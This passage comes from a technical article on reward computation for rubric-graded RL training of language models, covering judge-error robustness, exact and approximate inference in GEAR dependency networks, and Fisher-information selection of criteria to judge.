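The hidden factors sometimes correspond to recognizable features. On a set of peer reviews, one distractor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. On a safety dataset the correlation was only 0.12, so length is at most a small part of the distractor there.

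The same approach could separate quality from length across a rubric's criteria. But it assumes that quality is the strongest factor the scores share, and when one judge scores every criterion, that factor could instead be the judge's own taste.

### Errors that resemble quality

The source of an error also affects which reward is most robust to it. In corruption tests, Yazdani and colleagues flipped verdicts in eight ways, each with the same expected number of flips. The table shows how much more closely the item response reward reproduced the original GRPO advantages than a count of the corrupted passes did.

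| Where the errors fall | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All criteria, in both directions | −0.8 |
| All criteria, too lenient | +0.7 |
| Longer responses, too lenient | −1.2 |
| A mixture of errors in both directions and leniency | +0.1 |
| A fixed 30% of criteria, in both directions | +5.1 |
| The criteria that separate responses least | +2.0 |
| Criteria with hedged wording | +1.4 |
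| The longest criteria | +1.3 |

The item response reward beats counting in all four cases where errors concentrate on certain criteria, but loses when leniency favours longer responses, because those errors look like quality. The comparison favours counting, since the target is itself a count of the original passes. Without any errors, counting has 100% similarity to the target by definition, while the item response reward has 95.6% to 99.1%.

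These results are for a corruption level of 0.20, far above the 1.27% disagreement between repeated verdicts. In a separate test at 0.025, the item response reward preserved the order of about one percentage point more response pairs than rubric points did, but also reversed slightly more. Its larger advantages therefore matter mainly if the judge makes many consistent mistakes, which repeated calls can't reveal.

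Changing a response without changing its substance can reveal some of them. Zhao and colleagues had judges score responses from 1 to 10, both in their original form and after another model had added either a fake citation or decorations such as emojis. The fake citation moved the judges' average score by 0.33 points, and the decorations moved it by 0.51. The scores from CARE, which models hidden distractors, moved by 0.23 and 0.38, a little over a quarter less in each case. The same kind of test, applied to one criterion at a time, could measure how much a rubric judge's verdicts depend on length or tone, without human labels.

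## What exact and approximate inference cost

A network over criterion events needs the marginal probability of every event before it can produce a reward. GEAR, the network method from Lv and colleagues, approximates these marginals because calculating them exactly can take exponentially long. But most of their rubrics are small enough that the exact calculation also takes little compute, and either method takes very little compared with running the judge.

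### Four ways to calculate the marginals

Enumeration lists every pattern of criterion events, calculates each pattern's probability, and adds up the probabilities of the patterns in which a given criterion holds. With $K$ criteria there are $2^K$ patterns, so the potassium rubric has 16. HealthBench rubrics average 11.48 criteria, and $2^{11.48}$ is about 2,900. Each extra criterion doubles the work, so large rubrics account for most of the total. Two rubrics with 8 and 15 criteria average 11.5, but together they need about 33,000 patterns.

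Variable elimination gives the same exact answer by summing out one event at a time. In the potassium rubric with strong edges, we can start with C1, the statement that the reading is normal. C2 and C3 each have a probability of 0.9 if C1 holds and 0.18 if it fails. Averaging over those two cases leaves a small table for C2 and C3. Both hold with probability 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.18² = 0.3434, exactly one holds with probability 0.2491, and neither holds with probability 0.4074. C4 has a score of 0.8 and keeps a fifth of it for each failed parent, so its exact marginal is

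$$0.8 \times (0.3434 + 0.2 \times 0.2491 + 0.04 \times 0.4074) = 0.328$$

The amount of computation depends on how many events the largest leftover table contains. Under the best elimination order, this number is the graph's width $w$, and the computation grows roughly as $K \times 2^{w+1}$. The potassium graph has width 2. A chain of 100 criteria has width 1, so elimination needs about 100 tables with four entries each, while enumeration would have to go through about $10^{30}$ patterns.

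Forward sampling simulates the network. It draws C1 with probability 0.4, then draws C2 and C3 with the probabilities that follow from C1, and then draws C4. The share of draws in which C4 holds estimates its marginal. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error after $N$ draws:

$$P(|\text{error}| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 gives $N = \ln 40 / 0.0002$, or about 18,400 draws. This number doesn't depend on the number of criteria or the shape of the graph. It is higher than necessary, since about 8,500 draws would be enough for an event with a probability near 0.33. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

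The topological update visits each criterion and each edge in the graph once, multiplying approximate marginals as it goes. An average HealthBench rubric therefore takes about 22 steps.

| Method | Result | Work per response | Average HealthBench rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Exact | $2^K$ patterns | 2,900 patterns |
| Variable elimination | Exact | About $K \times 2^{w+1}$ table entries | 180 entries if the width is 3 |
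| Forward sampling | Within 0.01, with 95% confidence | 18,400 passes through the graph | 410,000 steps |
| Topological update | Approximate | Criteria plus edges | 22 steps |

Enumeration is better than sampling for rubrics with fewer than 15 criteria. These rubrics have fewer patterns to evaluate than the 18,400 draws used in sampling, so enumeration takes less work and is exact.

### The classical hardness results

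Cooper (1990) showed in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly could therefore also be used to quickly solve many scheduling and logic problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Exact inference can be hard because it can be used to determine whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true, which is a standard hard problem. For a formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables, we can build a network that flips a fair coin for each variable and has a final event that occurs exactly when the formula is true. The probability of that event is the share of the $2^n$ assignments that make the formula true, so it is above zero exactly when at least one such assignment exists.

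The theorem covers arbitrary networks. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that some classes of network have exact algorithms that take less than exponential time. GEAR's factors also can't express the "or" and "not" that a general formula needs, because a failed parent can only suppress its child. That rules out this construction, but it doesn't prove exact inference is easy in every large GEAR graph.

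Approximate inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard in general, as Dagum and Luby showed in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993). Their later paper, *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), states that the problem is hard even with a single observed event if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

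This hardness result is consistent with the 18,400 draws working for any graph, because it concerns the probability of one event given an observation of another. Suppose we observe that the formula is true and want the probability that its first variable is "yes". Forward sampling has to throw away every draw in which the formula is false. If only one assignment in $2^{50}$ makes it true, we will probably never see a usable draw.

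When nothing is observed, we keep every draw. For the same formula, the sampler would estimate the probability of the final event as 0, which is well within 0.01 of the truth, but the estimate wouldn't show whether the probability is exactly 0. The Princeton LIPS blog post *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* makes the related point that some distributions are easy to sample from even though no efficient method can calculate their probabilities.

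GEAR has no observed events because it uses the judge's scores to set conditional probabilities. Forward sampling is therefore safe for GEAR, even though an activation edge gives a child a probability of 0 when its parent fails. An extension that treated a high score on C2 as evidence for C1 would turn the scores into observations, and the second hardness result could then apply to large rubrics.

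The sampling guarantee also covers only absolute error. Dagum and Chavez (1993) explain in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that simulation methods have trouble with probabilities near zero. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 10% of its value takes about 380,000 draws. A reward rarely needs that precision. If all the weights are positive, the reward is a weighted average of the marginals, so an error of at most 0.01 in each one changes the reward by at most 0.01.

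### Where the topological update errs

The topological update gives C4 a probability of 0.264 instead of the exact 0.328, which lowers the potassium response's reward from 0.410 to 0.394. The other three marginals are exact, because C1 has no parents and C2 and C3 have one each.

The error comes from treating C2 and C3 as independent. The update gives each a probability of 0.468, so the probability that both hold comes out as 0.468² = 0.219. The correct value is 0.343, because C2 and C3 tend to succeed or fail together with C1. C4 is most likely to hold when C2 and C3 both hold, so the update underestimates C4's probability.

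We can correct this by treating C1's two states separately. If C1 holds, each parent multiplies C4's score by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. If C1 fails, each multiplies it by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.344. The exact marginal averages the two results:

$$0.8 \times (0.4 \times 0.92^2 + 0.6 \times 0.344^2) = 0.328$$

Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, discuss this method, called conditioning, for general networks. Conditioning fixes the states of a few events that together break every loop in the graph, solves the simpler graph for each combination of states, and averages the results. With $c$ such events, the simpler calculation runs $2^c$ times. Finding the best set of events is NP-hard, but they give a fast heuristic that finds a small one. In the potassium rubric, fixing C1 alone breaks every loop.

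The error in C4 equals 0.8 times the variance of the factor that C1 controls:

$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0.92 - 0.344)^2 = 0.064$$

The update's error would disappear if the judge were certain about C1, and it is largest when C1 scores 0.5. The update is therefore least accurate when the judge is unsure about the shared parent, which is also when the judge's mistakes do the most damage.

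The update's error can change a ranking. Suppose another response clearly states that the reading is normal but says little else, with scores of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 on C1 to C4. Its reward is 0.405 under both methods because there is no doubt about C1. The original response gets 0.394 under the update and 0.410 under exact inference, so it ranks below the new response under the update but above it under exact inference. Still, a judge's errors could easily reverse such a close comparison, since they gave the original response's reward a standard deviation of 0.16 earlier, which is ten times the update's error.

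### The update never gives too high a marginal

The update underestimates C4, and with GEAR's factors it can never overestimate any marginal. Let $q_i$ be the exact marginal of criterion $i$ and $\hat{q}_i$ the update's value. The exact marginal is the judge's score times the average of a product over the parents, and the claim follows from two inequalities:

$$q_i = p_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \lambda_{ij}^{\,1-C_j}\Big] \ \ge\ p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\lambda_{ij} + (1-\lambda_{ij})\,q_j\big) \ \ge\ \hat{q}_i$$

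For the left inequality, we can simulate the network by drawing an independent uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each criterion. The criterion holds if its number exceeds one minus its conditional probability given its parents. Raising a number can make more criteria hold but never makes one fail, because a parent that holds never lowers its child's probability. Raising a number therefore never lowers any factor $\lambda_{ij}^{\,1-C_j}$.

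Two quantities with this property can't be negatively correlated. For a single random number, take independent copies $U$ and $V$ and two non-decreasing functions $f$ and $g$. The product $(f(U)-f(V))(g(U)-g(V))$ is never negative, and its average is twice the covariance of $f(U)$ and $g(U)$. The result extends to many random numbers by induction. The average of a product of such factors is therefore at least the product of their averages, which is the middle expression.

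The right inequality follows by working down the graph. Criteria without parents have $\hat{q}_i = q_i$. If the update doesn't overestimate any parent of a criterion, replacing each $q_j$ in the middle expression with $\hat{q}_j$ gives $\hat{q}_i$ and cannot increase its value.

A second pass that keeps only the smallest parent factor at each criterion, instead of multiplying them all, also gives an upper limit on each marginal. This works because no factor exceeds 1, so the average of the product can't exceed the average of its smallest factor. For C4 the upper limit is 0.8 × 0.574 = 0.460, so the exact value is between 0.264 and 0.460 and the reward is between 0.394 and 0.443. Two quick passes could show when the approximation might matter enough to justify an exact calculation.

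If all the weights are positive, the update's reward is never too high. With penalties, the reward can be too high, because the update can underestimate the probability of a violation and so deduct too little.

### Agreement and speed in GEAR

Lv and colleagues checked the update against exact enumeration on rubrics from their three benchmarks. The errors in the table are average absolute differences, and the latency is the time the update takes per response once the judge has finished.

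| | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-response pairs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Average criteria | 11.48 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Error in marginals | 0.0068 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
| Error in reward | 0.0042 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 |
| Correlation with exact reward | 0.9968 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |
| Latency of the update | 4.1 ms | 1.7 ms | 1.3 ms |

The average errors are small partly because the update is exact for many criteria. On HealthBench, about 30% of dependent criteria have several parents if the share is the same as overall, which would be about a fifth of all criteria. If only those criteria contributed, their average error would be about 0.03, half of the error in C4. (Their descendants inherit some of the error, so the true average is probably lower.)

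The correlations are less informative for training than they look. The number of pairs on each benchmark equals its number of rubrics, so each rubric presumably contributed one response. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, where rewards usually vary less than across prompts. At a correlation of 0.9968, the scatter is about 8% of the overall spread in rewards. If the spread among responses to one prompt were a quarter as large and the scatter stayed the same, the correlation among those responses would be about 0.95.

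However, errors within a group may partly cancel, because all responses to a prompt share a graph and the update's errors in the marginals all go in the same direction. If every response loses about the same amount of reward, the advantages barely change. Comparing the advantages from exact and approximate inference for groups of eight responses would show whether this happens.

### When a rubric needs the approximation

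In the same check, Lv and colleagues enumerated the patterns for 5,000 HealthBench pairs, which suggests that the approximation isn't necessary at this size. An exact method would also fit easily within their 4.1 ms latency. The update takes about 0.2 ms per criterion or edge, while a processor can multiply two numbers in a few nanoseconds, so most of the time presumably goes to overhead, such as reading the graph and running interpreted code.

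For a rough comparison, suppose that compiled code on one processor core handles 10 million patterns per second. The last column covers the 896 responses in one of GEAR's training steps.

| Criteria | Patterns | Time per response | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.4 ms | 0.4 seconds |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3 ms | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 0.1 seconds | 94 seconds |
| 25 | 34 million | 3.4 seconds | 50 minutes |
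| 30 | 1.1 billion | 107 seconds | 27 hours |

Simple enumeration is practical up to about 15 criteria, or up to 20 if the work is split across several cores. Some rubrics are larger. In training on medical prompts, Yazdani and colleagues made 7,716 judge requests per step for 256 responses. Each request covered one criterion, so there were about 30 criteria per response, far too many for enumeration.

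Even at that size, variable elimination can give exact results without full enumeration by exploiting two kinds of structure. If a rubric with 12 criteria splits into unconnected groups of five, four and three, each group can be solved separately, which takes only 32 + 16 + 8 = 56 patterns. Criteria without children don't need enumerating either, since their marginals follow from their parents'.

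GEAR's graphs are also sparse. The average HealthBench graph has 11.48 criteria and 10.92 edges, and a single tree connecting that many criteria would have 10.48 edges. The graphs can't contain many loops unless they consist of several separate pieces, so their widths are probably small. If so, exact elimination would remain fast with 30 criteria. The update becomes necessary only when a rubric is both large and densely connected, and Lv and colleagues suggest more accurate inference for dense parts of a graph.

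For small rubrics, enumeration finds the joint probability of every pattern as well as the marginals. An author could then use a utility that isn't a sum of separate scores for each criterion, such as one that gives 3 points for C4 only when C1, C2 and C3 also hold. The network could also include alternatives, mutually exclusive criteria or evidence that passes from a child to its parent, none of which the update handles.

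(The item response reward from Yazdani and colleagues avoids the problem because it infers only one hidden quality. Finding the most probable value takes 40 rounds of bisection, each of which passes through the criteria once.)

### Judging takes most of the time

Generating and judging the responses take far longer than combining the scores. On medical prompts, the median training step in Yazdani and colleagues' ordinary GRPO run lasted 2,274 seconds. Generation took 460 seconds, judging took 1,451 and updating the model took 107. Judging was also the longest measured stage in all their other runs.

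At GEAR's 4.1 ms per response, the network would add about one second to a step with 256 responses, or less than 0.05% of the step's total time. The item response reward adds 2.8 seconds, even when it updates its estimates of the criteria at every step.

Judging uses so many tokens because the judge rereads the prompt and the response for every criterion. A sample of medical requests averaged 1,137 input tokens and six output tokens. A full step on medical prompts used about 11 million input tokens. GEAR puts up to four criteria in one request, which reduces the rereading but risks a halo effect.

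Judging time also depends on how many requests run at once. Yazdani and colleagues list a concurrency of eight for their judge, while Lv and colleagues allow up to 32 workers and give the judge its own machine. Running more requests at once would shorten the judging stage without reducing the number of tokens, so judging won't take 64% of the training step in every setup.

### Choosing criteria by Fisher information

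Judging fewer criteria reduces this computation. Yazdani and colleagues choose the criteria with the most Fisher information about the responses' hidden quality. A verdict is most informative when the response is about equally likely to pass or fail. For a criterion with discrimination 1, the information is 0.64 at a pass probability of 50%, 0.34 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%. Doubling the discrimination makes the information peak four times as high but half as wide.

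The adaptive version works on a group of responses to one prompt:

1. Calculate each unjudged criterion's information at the current estimate of each response's quality, and add it up over the group.
2. Judge every response on the criterion with the largest total.
3. Update the quality estimates, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with discrimination 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Before any judging, every response has an estimated quality of 0. At that quality, the middle criterion's information is 0.64, compared with 0.44 for each of the others, so the method judges it first. If every response passes, the estimated quality rises to 0.51. The hardest criterion's information is now 0.58 and the easiest's is only 0.27, so the method judges the hardest next. Computerized adaptive exams likewise follow a correct answer with a harder question.

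A simpler static version ranks the criteria once, at a quality of 0. To compare both versions with random selection, Yazdani and colleagues found the smallest share of criteria that kept the GRPO advantages 95% correlated with those from full judging. The table shows the share of criteria each method left unjudged, averaged over four datasets.

| Selection method | Responses from trained models | Responses from untrained models |
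|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest discrimination | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Static Fisher information | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| Adaptive Fisher information | 21.0% | 18.5% |

Choosing criteria by Fisher information saves about twice as many criteria as choosing them at random. Adapting the choice to the responses adds little, and does slightly worse on responses from untrained models. The adaptive version also has to wait for the judge to finish one criterion before choosing the next, while the static version can send all its requests at once. With eight responses per prompt and eight simultaneous requests, this waiting may add no time, but a faster judging system could be idle for much of the time.

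In training, Yazdani and colleagues judged only half of the criteria. The table compares this with judging all of them. Both use the same item response reward, with the criteria's estimated parameters held fixed.

| Median seconds per step | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half | Science, all criteria | Science, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 647 | 641 | 517 | 522 |
| Judging | 1,457 | 735 | 1,516 | 771 |
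| Model update | 124 | 223 | 167 | 186 |
| Whole step | 2,336 | 1,787 | 2,363 | 1,686 |

With half of the criteria, judging time fell by 49.6% on medical prompts and 49.1% on science prompts, almost exactly in proportion to the number of requests. The whole step became 23.5% and 28.7% shorter, respectively, because generation and the model update still took as long or longer. On medical prompts, a slower model update offset part of the time saved, although it has no obvious connection to how many criteria the judge scored. Each condition had only one training run, so the step times are less certain than the fall in requests. On science prompts, the slowest tenth of steps took at least 7,844 seconds with half of the criteria, compared with 3,169 seconds with all of them.

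The method also needs each criterion's difficulty and discrimination before it can choose which criteria to judge. Fitting the network that predicts them took 0.9 to 7.6 GPU hours per dataset, not counting the judge calls that produced its training verdicts. Adaptive selection can skip only a fifth of the criteria while keeping the advantages 95% correlated with those from full judging. Skipping half goes well beyond that limit, although the trained models' average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging.

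Selecting criteria by Fisher information can leave out the ones an author cares about most. Suppose each response has a 1% chance of recommending a dangerous drug. The criterion for that mistake provides very little information about overall quality, so the method would probably skip it. But the chance that at least one of eight responses makes the mistake is 7.7%, and a skipped criterion can't lower that response's reward. An author could avoid this by always judging the criteria that carry large penalties and using Fisher information to select from the rest.

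Summing the information from each criterion is also correct only under local independence. Two criteria with nearly the same wording can both look informative, so the method may request verdicts on both even though the second adds almost no information.

Judging parents before their children in the dependency graph can also save requests. If an activation parent scores 0, its child's score can't affect GEAR's reward, so the judge can skip the child. If a strong prerequisite scores 0, a child worth 3 points can contribute at most 0.6, so the judge could leave it until last. In the potassium rubric, the judge would start with C1, the criterion whose score affects GEAR's reward most.
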